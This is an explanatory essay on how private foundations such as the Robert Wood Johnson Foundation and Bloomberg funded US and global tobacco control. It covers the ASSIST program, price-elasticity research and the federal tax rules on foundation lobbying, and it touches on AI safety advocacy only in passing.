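# Philanthropic funding of tobacco control, from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to Bloomberg, compared with AI safety advocacy

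## Who paid for the fight against smoking before the large foundations arrived?

Tobacco control is the set of policies and programs that reduce smoking and exposure to smoke, and the movement that promotes them. In the United States it grew out of studies in the 1950s that linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and for about four decades it had little help from large foundations. In 1991 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF), a health foundation, began funding it. In the mid-2000s Michael Bloomberg, a media billionaire who was then mayor of New York City, began funding similar work in low- and middle-income countries. The two donors went on to supply much of the private money for campaigns against smoking. Advocates of AI safety, who press for laws and practices to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, also rely on a few donors, and the history of tobacco control funding gives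 them a long precedent.

Most tobacco control works by changing the conditions under which people smoke. The best-documented tool is the excise tax on cigarettes, usually a fixed sum per pack. *The Conceptual Framework*, a chapter by Moon, Havlicek and colleagues in a National Cancer Institute history, cites estimates that a 10 percent rise in price cuts demand for cigarettes by about 4 percent, largely because some people then do not smoke at all. Smoke-free laws ban smoking in workplaces, restaurants and other public places. They protect nonsmokers and may also lead some smokers to quit, though early studies of workplace bans disagreed on that. Governments can also limit cigarette advertising and restrict sales to minors. Doctors' advice, telephone quit lines, nicotine gum and patches help people who already want to stop. Public campaigns, through paid advertisements or news coverage that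 advocates seek out, warn of the danger and build support for the other measures. Taxes, smoking bans and advertising limits usually need a law, so somebody has to pay for political work as well as health education.

### Charities, members and taxpayers

The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association did much of the early work. The Cancer Society supported some of the studies that tied smoking to cancer, offered free classes for quitters and urged smokers to stop at its yearly Great American Smokeout. In 1982 the three charities formed the Coalition on Smoking OR Health. According to *Structure and Communications* (Beasley, Garcia and colleagues, 2020), the coalition drafted model legislation and position statements for its state groups and tracked state tobacco laws. The charities' great asset was their volunteers. The Cancer Society alone had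 two million of them and 3,400 local units in 1988, according to a count from a government meeting that year cited in *The Historical Context* (Vollinger, Moon and Greenwald, 2020).

Smaller groups campaigned for the rights of nonsmokers. Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg (2021), in *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking*, name two that are still active: Action on Smoking and Health, the oldest anti-tobacco organization in the country, and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. These groups grew in the 1970s, as research began to show that secondhand smoke was harmful too. The Bridgespan Group's *Tobacco Control* (2017), a case study by a consultancy for nonprofits, describes them as "funded largely by concerned citizens". Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights went from city to city, coaching local leaders and using the press. By 1992 more than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances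 to protect nonsmokers, so a movement without a rich patron could win at least small laws. Local laws were vulnerable, however, because a state legislature could pass a preemption law, which forbids towns and counties to adopt stricter rules than the state's own.

Government was slow to join the fight against smoking. In the 1950s, the prevailing view at the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, was that it should present the facts and leave campaigning to others. After the surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking caused cancer, many state health departments paid for tobacco programs from their own budgets, mostly to help individuals quit. The National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, spent nearly $250 million between 1982 and 1989 on trials involving more than 10 million people in 33 states. Vollinger and colleagues describe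 this as the largest program of its kind in the world.

By then, more than 100 trials had helped many individuals quit, but smoking nationwide had not fallen by much. Researchers concluded that helping smokers one at a time would not be enough and turned to prices, rules and social norms. California got the money to try this on a large scale in 1988, when its voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. The law reserved 20 percent of the new revenue for tobacco control (Sparks, *Advocacy as a Tobacco Control Strategy*).

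Smoking was already in decline before the first large foundation arrived. Manufacturers sold about 4,290 cigarettes per American adult in 1963, 3,940 in 1979 and 2,720 in 1991, a fall of more than a third that came mostly in the 1980s. Any estimate of the lives a later donor saved has to allow for a decline that began before the donor arrived.

### ASSIST

The biggest public program, the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST), began in October 1991, the same year as RWJF's work. It was a project of the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society, and it ran in 17 states until September 1999. Despite its name, it was closer to a campaign than to an experiment. The institute meant to apply the lessons of earlier trials, and it put less than 5 percent of the money into evaluation.

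The project needed the approval of the institute's outside scientific advisers, who met in October 1988. Joseph Cullen, who led the institute's smoking program, told them that the institute could not do the job without an army and that the Cancer Society could supply one. Kenneth Warner, a tobacco researcher on the panel, asked whether it was wise to start before the results of the institute's current community trial were in. He also feared that choosing a single charity as the main partner would divide the health groups. Cullen answered that the project would lose momentum if it waited and that the other charities could join the coalitions. Another adviser asked why the states would get contracts and not grants. Cullen said that with a grant, "we would have no control over it." The advisers approved the plan unanimously, but the dispute over the main partner continued until the project ended.

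In January 1990 the institute invited state health departments to apply. More than 35 did, and reviewers judged 23 proposals technically acceptable. The institute chose 17 of these based on merit, cost, and geographic and ethnic spread. Each state was to spend two years planning and five years carrying out the plan, though the institute later extended the schedule by a year. Each health department had to work with the Cancer Society's division in its state and build a state coalition, an alliance of health charities, medical societies and local groups that campaigns for tobacco policy. By 1996 the 17 states had 255 state and local coalitions with more than 2,900 members.

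The coalitions had three kinds of work: changing policy, getting the issue into the mass media, and providing services such as help with quitting. The guidelines put policy ahead of services and set four aims for it:

- an end to nonsmokers' exposure to smoke
- higher tobacco taxes
- limits on tobacco advertising and promotion
- less access to tobacco for minors

The partnership also solved the legal problem that a government agency could not lobby or openly attack the tobacco industry. The Cancer Society could pay for both because it used only its own money for ASSIST. The industry still fought the program from the start by calling its advocacy illegal lobbying.

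Stillman and Schmitt, in *The ASSIST Evaluation Project*, put the project's budget at about $22.5 million a year, or $180 million over eight years. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Study*, a newspaper report on the evaluation, gives federal spending as $128 million. The figures may differ because they count different things. The institute paid a contractor more than $23 million to coordinate the project and train the states, and Beasley and colleagues value the Cancer Society's contribution at $25 million to $30 million. Adding both amounts to the $128 million gives a total close to $180 million.

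Adult smoking fell by about three percentage points in the ASSIST states, 0.63 points more than elsewhere, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Cigarette consumption per person did not fall significantly faster in the ASSIST states than elsewhere. The comparison was hard to make because the institute had picked states that looked capable of doing the work, and other states soon had similar programs with money from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or RWJF.

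Estimates of how many fewer smokers there would have been if ASSIST had run nationwide also conflict. The newspaper gives 278,700 and Sparks gives 1,213,000. The larger number fits the result better, because 0.63 percentage points of some 200 million adults is more than 1.2 million people. The smaller number is roughly 0.63 percent of the country's smokers rather than of all its adults.

### What the industry spent

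Over the same years, the cigarette companies spent an average of $5.7 billion a year on marketing. ASSIST's annual budget was about 0.4 percent of that. (Stillman and Schmitt give 0.03 percent, but that doesn't match their own figures.) The companies' spending also rose and fell by far more than the program's entire cost. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which collects the companies' reports, spending was $6.03 billion in 1993, then fell by $1.2 billion in a single year before rising to a record $6.73 billion in 1998.

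Not all of this spending was on persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission counts price discounts as promotion, and by the time of its *Cigarette Report for 2021* (2023), discounts to retailers and wholesalers made up 86 percent of the $8.06 billion total. Discounts may be a worse problem for tobacco control than advertising, since a company that lowers the shelf price undoes part of an excise tax.

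Figures for the industry's political spending are much less precise. Stillman and Schmitt say only that it spent "tens of millions of dollars" to defeat policy measures in the 1990s. For a later period, Schillo, Boonn and colleagues (2021), in *Educating the public and lawmakers about tobacco industry interference*, give $28.3 million for lobbying and $9 billion a year for marketing. If these figures are any guide, advocates were much less outspent in lobbying than in marketing, so a few million dollars could matter in a fight over a state tax but not in competing with the industry's advertising.

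In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the cigarette companies settled lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers by promising yearly payments to 46 states. The Bridgespan Group puts the total at $206 billion over 25 years, while Stillman and Schmitt put it at more than $300 billion. The agreement also restricted some kinds of marketing, gave the public access to internal company documents and paid for a new anti-smoking charity, the American Legacy Foundation.

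### Private foundations, public charities and dominant funders

US tax law treats the Cancer Society and RWJF differently. The Cancer Society is a public charity, which draws on broad public support and may lobby within limits. RWJF is a private foundation, the kind of charity that usually gets its money from one donor, family or company, and it must pay a tax on anything it spends on lobbying. The law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence specific legislation by addressing lawmakers or urging the public to do so, and it excludes most research and education. A foundation can therefore fund a study showing that cigarette taxes reduce smoking, but it would be taxed on money it spent asking a senator to vote for a bill to raise them.

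Before 1991, no private donor seems to have been a dominant funder of tobacco control, meaning one whose share of the field's money is so large that its arrival or departure changes what the field can do. Members kept the nonsmokers' groups going, and the health charities could raise money from millions of small donors whether or not a particular foundation liked their plans. The National Cancer Institute came closest to dominance, at least in research and then in the ASSIST states. It also withdrew in an orderly way. Its contracts ended on September 30, 1999, and a CDC program took over the next day, with roughly $1 million a year available to each state.

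### The main gifts since 1991

- 1991: RWJF begins its work on tobacco, which its own retrospective dates from 1991 to 2010.
- 1993–94: RWJF launches SmokeLess States, a program of grants to state coalitions. The Bridgespan Group puts its spending on state and national coalitions from 1994 to 2010 at $135 million in 2017 dollars.
- 1995: RWJF, the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and other funders create the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (CTFK), a national advocacy group. The Bridgespan Group values RWJF's support for it at the equivalent of $127 million.
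- 2005–06: Bloomberg starts paying for tobacco control in poorer countries through a new program, the Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use. His foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, counts its giving from 2005, while CTFK dates the launch to 2006.
- March 2012: Bloomberg adds $220 million. Myers (2012), in *Bloomberg Philanthropies Continues its Life-Saving Leadership In Global Fight Against Tobacco*, gives the new total as more than $600 million, so the earlier commitments came to roughly $380 million.
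- By 2016: Bloomberg and Bill Gates set up a fund to help developing countries defend their tobacco laws in court, as Rhodan (2016), in *Billionaire Michael Bloomberg Wants to Make the World Quit Smoking*, reports.
- December 2016: Bloomberg commits $360 million more, for a total of nearly $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg Commits $360 Million to Reduce Tobacco Use*.
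- February 2023: Bloomberg commits $420 million over four years. Bloomberg Philanthropies puts the total since 2005 at more than $1.58 billion, which implies that he had committed about $160 million in other sums since the end of 2016.
- June 2025: Bloomberg announces a $20 million fund to help countries put tobacco control measures into effect, the subject of Ravelo (2025), in *Michael Bloomberg announces new $20M fund for tobacco control*.

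## Why did the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation take on tobacco, and what did it pay for first?

RWJF was the country's largest health foundation, but for its first 20 years it did almost nothing about tobacco, the leading preventable cause of death. It concentrated on access to medical care, and before 1988 it had made only six grants on substance abuse of any kind. That year it added alcohol and illegal drugs to its priorities, but not tobacco, and committed $26.4 million to Fighting Back, a program of community projects against drugs.

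Steven Schroeder, a physician and former CDC epidemiologist who became the foundation's president in 1990 or 1991 (accounts differ), pushed it to take on tobacco. He was surprised to find it doing so little about smoking, according to Marchetti (1996), in *Charities Try to Snuff Out Smoking*, though he had already raised the subject in his job interview. He recounts the interview in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's annual report *The Challenge of Substance Abuse* (2000), where he also tries to explain the earlier neglect. Nobody on the staff had argued for the issue, addiction carried a stigma, the tobacco and alcohol companies were powerful, and people smoked heavily at the board's own meetings.

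In 1991 Schroeder and the trustees held a retreat to discuss new goals. Nobody disputed the medical case against tobacco, but the trustees worried about whether the foundation would get drawn into fights over legalizing drugs, how tobacco companies would react, and whether it should try to influence people's choices about legal products. Marchetti reports that some also worried about the foundation's lack of experience with tobacco.

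Schroeder answered that smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that 3,000 children took it up every day. A handful of trustees strongly supported him, and some argued that a health foundation could not fight illegal drugs while ignoring two legal ones that did more damage. The board agreed to a compromise in which RWJF would work on tobacco and alcohol but start with young people, who could not legally buy either. Schroeder recalls that even this almost failed. A couple of years later, when the board was considering grants on health care reform, a trustee who had loudly opposed the tobacco work pleaded, "Can't we do something noncontroversial, like smoking?" Nearly all of this account comes from Schroeder, who gave it after he had won.

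### Where the money went

RWJF's commitments for substance abuse of all kinds rose from $0.9 million in 1990 to $25.5 million in 1991 and reached $139.9 million in 2000. On tobacco alone, it had spent more than $80 million by October 1996, by Marchetti's count, and nearly $700 million by 2009, so nearly nine-tenths of the money came after the first five years. The 2009 figure comes from an outside review that RWJF commissioned, which Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, summarizes in its *BJS Tobacco Report* (2013). RWJF spent about as much again on alcohol and illegal drugs, according to *Two Decades of Investment in Substance-Use Prevention and Treatment* (Binkley, Mack and Preskill, 2014), and the two sums are easy to confuse.

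The tobacco money went to four kinds of work: policy research, state coalitions, a national center (CTFK) and treatment for smokers.

| Program | Start | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmokeLess States | 1993 | State coalitions | $99 million |
| Treatment programs, combined | 1995 | Helping smokers quit | $86 million |
| CTFK | 1996 | National advocacy and communications | $84 million |
| Substance Abuse Policy Research Program | 1994 | Research on tobacco, alcohol and drug policy | $38 million |
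| Bridging the Gap | 1997 | Research on young people's health behavior | $19.2 million |
| Grants alongside federal tobacco research centers | 1999 | Policy research and communication | $14 million |
| Tobacco Policy Research and Evaluation Program | 1992 | Research on tobacco policy | $5 million |

These amounts come to about $345 million, or half of the total, so the rest presumably went to RWJF's hundreds of other grants. Several of the figures are uncertain. Estimates for SmokeLess States range from $88 million to $104 million, and the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, also uses $99 million. CTFK's three grants of $20 million, $50 million and $14 million add up to $84 million, but Open Philanthropy also gives a total of $95 million.

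The treatment grants paid for research into which methods helped people quit and for efforts to get doctors to use them. One program, Smoke-Free Families, supported 42 pilot studies on helping pregnant women stop. RWJF also tried to change how health plans were graded on HEDIS, a national report card, reasoning that plans would do more for smokers if this raised their scores. In 1995 one of its grants paid for a survey of more than 400 researchers and health plan leaders on what to measure. The next year HEDIS adopted a measure of whether a doctor or other provider had advised a smoker to quit in the past year. In 1997, 61 percent of smokers in about 375 plans said they had received this advice, and by 2002 the figure was 65 percent. That is a small gain, and many smokers who are advised to quit don't. Open Philanthropy also found little testimony from inside the plans about how much RWJF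 had to do with the gain.

### The first research program

In January 1992 the trustees approved $5 million over two years for the Tobacco Policy Research and Evaluation Program. RWJF wanted to know which policies would reduce smoking and whether governments and companies could carry them out. Most researchers in the field were then studying who smoked and who got cancer. Research probably also suited a nervous board, since studying cigarette taxes did not commit the foundation to supporting them.

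The program paid for 22 projects in two rounds, in 1993 and 1994, at an average of at most about $227,000 each. The grantees included economists, lawyers, physicians, psychologists and political scientists. Some were already well known for work on tobacco, and others brought methods from other fields. Frank Chaloupka, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, received a grant in the first round. In his talk *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research*, Chaloupka (2009) said the foundation differed from other funders because it backed junior researchers, took risks on big projects and had a network of advocates ready to use the results.

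In 1994 the board widened the program to cover alcohol and illegal drugs and renamed it the Substance Abuse Policy Research Program, with $11 million for the first three years. In 2000 it approved another $25 million over five years. Within about a decade the program had paid for 24 studies of tobacco taxes and prices alone. RWJF also partnered with two federal institutes. They awarded $14.5 million to set up tobacco research centers at seven academic institutions, and RWJF promised $14 million over five years for policy research and communication (NIH, *Federal Institutes and The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Create Tobacco Use Research*, 1999).

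### Cigarette prices and teenagers

Chaloupka's work on prices became the program's most useful product for advocates. *Price, Tobacco Control Policies and Youth Smoking* (Chaloupka and Grossman, 1996), funded by RWJF and the CDC, analyzed surveys of 110,717 students in the eighth, tenth and twelfth grades. The paper used each student's county to match the answers to state cigarette prices and local smoking rules, then estimated how price affected the chance that a teenager smoked and the number of cigarettes young smokers consumed.

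Economists express such effects as a price elasticity, the percentage change in consumption for each 1 percent rise in price. Chaloupka and Grossman's average for teenagers was −1.313. A 10 percent price rise would therefore cut the number of cigarettes teenagers smoke by about 13 percent, roughly three times the effect on adults. About half of the cut would come because the number of teenage smokers would fall by nearly 7 percent, and the rest because those who still smoked would smoke less.

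The estimates behind that average range from −0.846 to −1.702. States with high cigarette taxes often had other strong measures, and a few spent part of the tax on campaigns against smoking. If a model leaves those measures out, the estimated effect of price includes their effects too. If it includes them all, they vary so closely with price that their effects are hard to separate. Chaloupka and Grossman estimated models with and without these measures. They also repeated the analysis without students who lived within 25 miles of a state with cheaper cigarettes, which raised the estimates. Even the smallest estimate implies that a 10 percent price rise would reduce teenage smoking by more than 8 percent.

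They then calculated that a tax increase of 75 cents a pack, which the Clinton administration had proposed to help pay for health care reform, would have cut youth smoking in half. This assumes that teenagers would respond to a sudden national increase as they seemed to respond to differences between states. But local attitudes may partly explain those differences, because a state where people dislike smoking may both tax cigarettes more and have fewer young smokers.

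Chaloupka later recalled that when RWJF started, the conventional wisdom was that taxes would not affect smoking because it was so addictive. Economists knew that higher prices did reduce smoking. In 1993 an expert group convened by the National Cancer Institute put the price elasticity for the whole population between −0.3 and −0.5, and a 1981 estimate that Grossman helped produce was −1.44 for teenagers. Economists still disagreed about whether young people were more sensitive to price than adults. In 1991 Wasserman and colleagues had found no significant effect of price in a sample of 1,891 young people, and an earlier study by Chaloupka had found that people aged 17 to 24 were less responsive to price than older people. The new work tested this on a far larger sample.

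In *Price, Tobacco Control Policies and Smoking Among Young Adults*, Chaloupka and Wechsler (1995) put the price elasticity of smoking among college students at −1.43, but by the following year Chaloupka was citing −1.11 from the same research. The economists Gruber and Zinman later found a large response to price among older teenagers in three sets of data, but no clear response among younger ones. The case for using taxes to stop teenagers smoking is therefore much stronger for 17-year-olds than for 13-year-olds.

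Chaloupka and Grossman also found that limits on sales to minors did little, most likely because hardly anyone enforced them. The foundation had chosen to start with the young because they could not legally buy cigarettes, so the obvious policy was to enforce the ban on sales. But its own research pointed toward a tax, which adult smokers would pay too, and that raised the question of adult choice that the trustees had hoped to put off.

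### Nicotine as a drug

John Slade, a New Jersey physician, used his RWJF support to study whether cigarettes met the federal definition of a drug, which includes any product, other than food, that its maker intends to affect the structure or function of the body. If they did, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might be able to regulate them without a new law. Slade gathered court documents, patents, industry newsletters and papers by tobacco company scientists. He concluded that tobacco products were much like pharmaceuticals, and his analysis helped FDA staff see the resemblance.

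In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug, and it cited Slade's commentary at length. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency this power, and Congress did not grant it until 2009. RWJF's outside reviewers count the 2009 law among the eventual results of the early research, but more than a decade and a lost court case separate the two, so many other causes could have contributed.

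### What the evaluators counted

RWJF hired the Lewin Group, a health care consultancy, to evaluate the program. By January 1997 the 22 projects had produced 39 articles in peer-reviewed journals and 54 conference presentations. The FDA cited six of the studies in the commentary accompanying its 1996 rule. About a quarter of the early grantees who gave interviews said they were relatively new to tobacco policy.

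These are good results for $5 million. The grantees finished their work quickly, it met scholarly standards, and at least one agency used it. But the results don't show what would have happened without the money. Three-quarters of the interviewed researchers were already in the field and might have found other funders. The evaluators did not credit the program with the increase in articles on tobacco policy, which appeared at more than twice the old rate by mid-1996. That comparison starts at the end of 1985, years before the first grant. As Open Philanthropy points out, six citations are hard to judge without knowing how many other studies the FDA cited. An agency may also cite research to defend a decision it has already made.

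### Complaints of caution

Some older campaigners thought funding research was a timid use of money. John Banzhaf, who ran Action on Smoking and Health on $1.2 million a year, told Marchetti that foundations stuck to education and policy research and avoided anything on the cutting edge. He believed lawsuits achieved more per dollar. He was hardly neutral, since his group brought lawsuits, but it had helped get smoking banned on domestic flights with very little foundation money.

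RWJF twice turned down Doctors Ought to Care, a group that ridiculed cigarette brands and protested at sporting events sponsored by tobacco companies. In 1992 a program officer explained that the broadcast advertising the group wanted to buy would be enormously expensive and was not a strategic use of grants. Four years later the foundation made its $20 million grant to CTFK, which planned to fight tobacco through advertising and public relations. RWJF may have changed its mind about advertising or preferred a more respectable group.

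Academics had the same difficulty. Robin Hobart of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights described a researcher in Arizona who wanted to study how smoking rules affected restaurants' business. RWJF had rejected her proposal, and she did not know whom else to ask. Hobart asked what people were supposed to do if RWJF was "the only game in town" and turned them down. Nancy Kaufman, an RWJF vice president, said the foundation might get several hundred applications for a tobacco program and be able to fund only 20. She wanted other foundations to join in, but some told her that RWJF already dominated the field.

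### From research to tax campaigns

California's voters had approved a higher cigarette tax in 1988, and ASSIST had made higher taxes one of its four policy aims, before RWJF paid for any studies. The research RWJF funded gave advocates a number to cite to legislators and a reason to make taxes one of their top priorities. It also let them present a tax on all smokers as a way to protect children.

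The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's early grantees mostly taught the public about the harm of smoking, and later ones pressed for policies such as higher taxes, according to the foundation's *Leveraging Policy Advocacy Skills to Tackle the Nation's Toughest Health Challenges* (2012). The change became formal in 2000, when the foundation told SmokeLess States coalitions to work only on policy. A conference abstract, *SmokeLess States*, lists clean indoor air, excise taxes and insurance coverage for treatment as the three permitted subjects, with up to $44 million available. Chaloupka and Grossman's paper supported the first two. It gave no such support to limits on sales to minors, which were not on the new list.

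Chaloupka helped explain the findings to policymakers and advocates. He wrote short policy briefs, testified to legislators, briefed the state coalitions and worked with CTFK to estimate how a given tax increase would affect revenue, smoking and deaths. His first rule was "Don't talk like an economist!" In 2005 he and a colleague did the same for a study of state spending on prevention, and CTFK issued 50 press releases, one for each state. According to the Maine release, full funding would keep 19,870 children from smoking.

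RWJF also chose Chaloupka to evaluate SmokeLess States, and its outside reviewers later commissioned him to estimate the effect of the whole effort on smoking and deaths. So one economist supplied the evidence for taxes, the figures that advocates used to win them, and much of the evidence that the advocacy had worked. His estimates may well be right, and others have also found that older teenagers respond to price. But an evaluation by someone who had not taken part in the advocacy would have been more convincing.

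## How can a foundation that may not lobby pay for campaigns to change the law?

By 2000 RWJF wanted its state coalitions to work only on policy, and most of the policies it had in mind needed a vote. But section 4945 of the US tax code taxes private foundations on their lobbying. In the 1990s a foundation owed 10 percent of what it spent on lobbying, and a manager who knowingly approved the spending owed 2.5 percent, up to $5,000. Congress doubled these figures in 2006. A foundation that fails to correct the mistake, mainly by getting the money back if it can, owes a further 100 percent, which makes the rule work as a ban. Today a foundation that spent $100,000 on lobbying would owe $20,000 at first and another $100,000 if it did not correct the mistake.

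The ban still lets a foundation pay for research and education. The foundation can also support a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not direct its money to the lobbying.

### What counts as lobbying

Direct lobbying means communicating with legislators, their staff or officials who help write laws to take a side on specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying means taking a side on specific legislation in a message to the public and urging people to act, for example by writing to their senator. In a ballot measure the voters are the lawmakers, so telling them how to vote in an advertisement is direct lobbying. The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), which the Treasury had last amended in August 1990, so the same rules applied throughout RWJF's work on tobacco.

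Only attempts to influence legislation count as lobbying. The IRS (2004), the federal tax agency, confirmed in a letter answering a charity's questions that foundations may try to influence government agencies' regulations. A foundation could therefore pay a group to argue openly for the FDA's 1996 rule on nicotine, but it could not earmark money for a group to press Congress for a bill giving the FDA the power to regulate nicotine.

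Foundations may also discuss broad social problems, even ones that a legislature is considering, if they do not address the merits of a specific bill. Three further exceptions let them deal more directly with a bill.

The most useful exception covers "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the name, such a study may conclude that a bill is badly needed and even name the undecided senators on the committee, provided it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. The exception no longer applies if the study includes a call for readers to write to those senators. A foundation can also lose the exception by favoring one side in how it distributes the material. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation does this by broadcasting the case for a bill at 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the case against it at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

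Advocates often use such research later, as they did with Chaloupka's studies of cigarette prices. Using a study in direct lobbying does not turn the study into lobbying. Using it in a grassroots campaign can, but the foundation that paid for it is normally not treated as having funded lobbying unless its main purpose in making the grant was lobbying, or it knew or should have known at the time that lobbying was the charity's main purpose in doing the study.

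The next exception lets a foundation give technical advice to a legislature that requests it in writing. The request must come from the legislature itself, a committee or a subcommittee, so a letter from a single senator is not enough. If a committee asks for an opinion on a bill, the foundation may give one, and the opinion need not be balanced.

Foundations may also lobby in self-defense, on matters that could affect their existence, powers or tax status. This exception does not cover the causes they support. RWJF could have lobbied against a bill to restrict foundations' grants, but not against one to abolish a state's tobacco program.

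The California Wellness Foundation showed how far a foundation could go without lobbying. In 1994 tobacco companies backed Proposition 188, a ballot measure that would have imposed statewide smoking restrictions while repealing existing state and local smoking laws. The foundation gave $4 million to a nonprofit advertising agency to inform voters about the measure. The campaign presented the arguments on both sides without telling anyone how to vote. It also named the supporters, who included five major tobacco companies, and the opponents, who included the big health charities. Naming them was legal and may have been as persuasive as a slogan. Voters rejected the measure, though that does not show that the campaign changed the result. Drew Altman, president of the Kaiser Family Foundation, told Marchetti that the campaign was the "most valiant, aggressive thing" anyone had done in the area.

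### Two safe ways to fund a charity that lobbies

A foundation can also leave the lobbying to a public charity. The regulation protects two kinds of grant, which lawyers call safe harbors.

With a general support grant, the foundation gives money to the charity as a whole, and the charity decides how to spend it. The foundation owes no tax if the grant is not earmarked for lobbying, meaning there is no oral or written agreement to use it that way. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells the foundation it tries to influence its state's mental health laws, then spends the grant on doing so. The foundation still owes no tax. It would normally owe none even if the charity later lost its tax exemption for lobbying too much, provided the foundation neither controlled the charity nor knew about the change before making the grant.

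A project grant pays for a particular piece of work, which may include lobbying. Again, the foundation must not earmark its money for lobbying, and its grants to the project in any year must not exceed the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. If a project costs $500,000 and the charity plans to spend $100,000 of that on lobbying, one foundation can give up to $400,000. If it gives $450,000, it has made a taxable expenditure of $50,000.

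The limit applies to each foundation separately. A second foundation could give the remaining $100,000, and neither would owe tax, even though together they had paid for the whole project, including its lobbying. They could also give $250,000 each. According to the IRS, a foundation does not have to consider who else funds the project, even when the charity's proposal names only private foundations as funders. The rule therefore restricts a project most when it depends on a single foundation, such as RWJF, because it then has to find other money for its lobbying.

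The foundation can rely on a budget signed by an officer of the charity unless it has reason to doubt it. This protects the foundation the first time a charity spends more on lobbying than it planned, but not if the foundation finds out and the charity does it again. Suppose a charity has a project with a budget of $100,000 a year, half of it for lobbying, and a foundation gives $40,000 a year. If the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year, the foundation's first payment is still not taxable. But if the foundation learns of this and pays another $40,000, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, only $10,000 of the second payment escapes tax and the other $30,000 is taxable.

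An instruction from the foundation can make part of a grant taxable when it otherwise would not be. In another of the regulation's examples, a foundation tells a charity to hire a particular person to spend $20,000 of its grant on lobbying. That $20,000 is taxable, even though the grant is no larger than the non-lobbying part of the budget. A foundation that wants a law passed therefore has to choose a charity with the same aim and leave the details to the charity.

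### The limit on the charity

Public charities have a separate limit of their own. By default, lobbying may be no more than an "insubstantial" part of what a charity does, a standard so vague that many charities stay well below it. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can choose a limit in dollars instead, based on its yearly spending on its charitable purposes. For a charity that spends $2 million, the calculation is:

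- 20 percent of the first $500,000, or $100,000
- 15 percent of the next $500,000, or $75,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000, or $50,000
- 5 percent of the remaining $500,000, or $25,000

The charity may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, including up to a quarter, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying. It owes a 25 percent tax on anything above either limit and can lose its exemption if it exceeds a limit by more than 50 percent on average over four years. The total limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year, so large charities may spend a much smaller share of their budgets on lobbying than small ones.

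The two sets of rules apply separately. If the $2 million charity runs the $500,000 project described above, the project's $100,000 of lobbying counts toward the charity's $250,000 limit, whoever gave the money.

A 501(c)(4) social welfare organization can lobby without a dollar limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. A private foundation may give to one, but the safe harbors do not apply. The grant agreement must forbid using the money for lobbying, and the foundation must get reports on how the group spent it. These groups therefore need other donors for their political work. Section 4945 does not apply to people who give their own money directly or through a company, as some donors to AI safety do.

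### RWJF's extra caution

RWJF was more cautious than the law required. It could have given its state coalitions general support and let them decide how much to spend on lobbying within their own legal limits. Instead it had them raise matching funds from other sources, and they paid for lobbying out of those.

For a project grant, a match of this kind was partly a way to obey the law, because someone other than RWJF had to fund the lobbying in the budget. But the law did not require RWJF to make coalitions find that money, or to keep its own money out of lobbying, since it could have given general support instead. The IRS also confirmed that a grant agreement with a public charity need not ban lobbying.

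RWJF applied the same restriction to CTFK. According to William Corr, CTFK's executive director, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block*, RWJF was paying $10 million a year toward a budget of $15 million, and lobbying was the only major part of the work its money did not support. Under section 501(h), a charity of that size could spend about $900,000 a year on lobbying, which the other $5 million could easily have covered. The restriction therefore probably made little difference to CTFK, but it would have mattered much more to a small coalition with no other large donor.

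The caution also made it easier for RWJF to answer opponents who accused it of paying for lobbying, because it could point to separate money instead of explaining what earmarking meant. In the 1990s the tobacco industry was making this kind of accusation against ASSIST, the other large tobacco control program.

### Why ASSIST had different rules

ASSIST ran on federal contracts, so the rules for foundations did not apply to its government money. At first, state health departments could use that money to lobby state and local lawmakers, nonprofit contractors could use it to lobby only local ones, and nobody could use it to lobby Congress. From October 1996, an appropriations law barred using it to lobby state legislatures. A broader ban, which also covered local councils, applied to ASSIST only from October 1998, when its contracts were extended for a year. None of these restrictions applied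 to the charities' own money.

The industry helped write the broader ban. *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, by White, Bero and colleagues, examined about 1,350 internal industry documents that mentioned the program. In one from December 1994, the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' trade group, reported that "we were able to attach an amendment" to a law on federal contracts. The amendment barred contractors from lobbying with federal money at any level of government. It took effect on October 1, 1995, and 17 days later a grocers' association allied with the industry accused Minnesota's ASSIST program of illegal lobbying. The state health department replied that the new rule applied only to later contracts.

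In August 1992 Senators Malcolm Wallop, Orrin Hatch and Mitch McConnell wrote to the health secretary objecting that the government was about to "finance one side of a public policy debate." Much of the letter closely matches a memo that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had faxed more than four months earlier. The argument is still serious, because smokers pay taxes, and some would not have wanted to fund a campaign for higher cigarette taxes. It is weaker against RWJF, which was spending private money, though it was tax-exempt.

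### Records requests

The industry began by requesting documents under the federal Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, which let citizens see what their government is doing. The requests were legal. A firm working for Philip Morris sent at least one to each of the 17 ASSIST states. Later requests drew on information from earlier ones.

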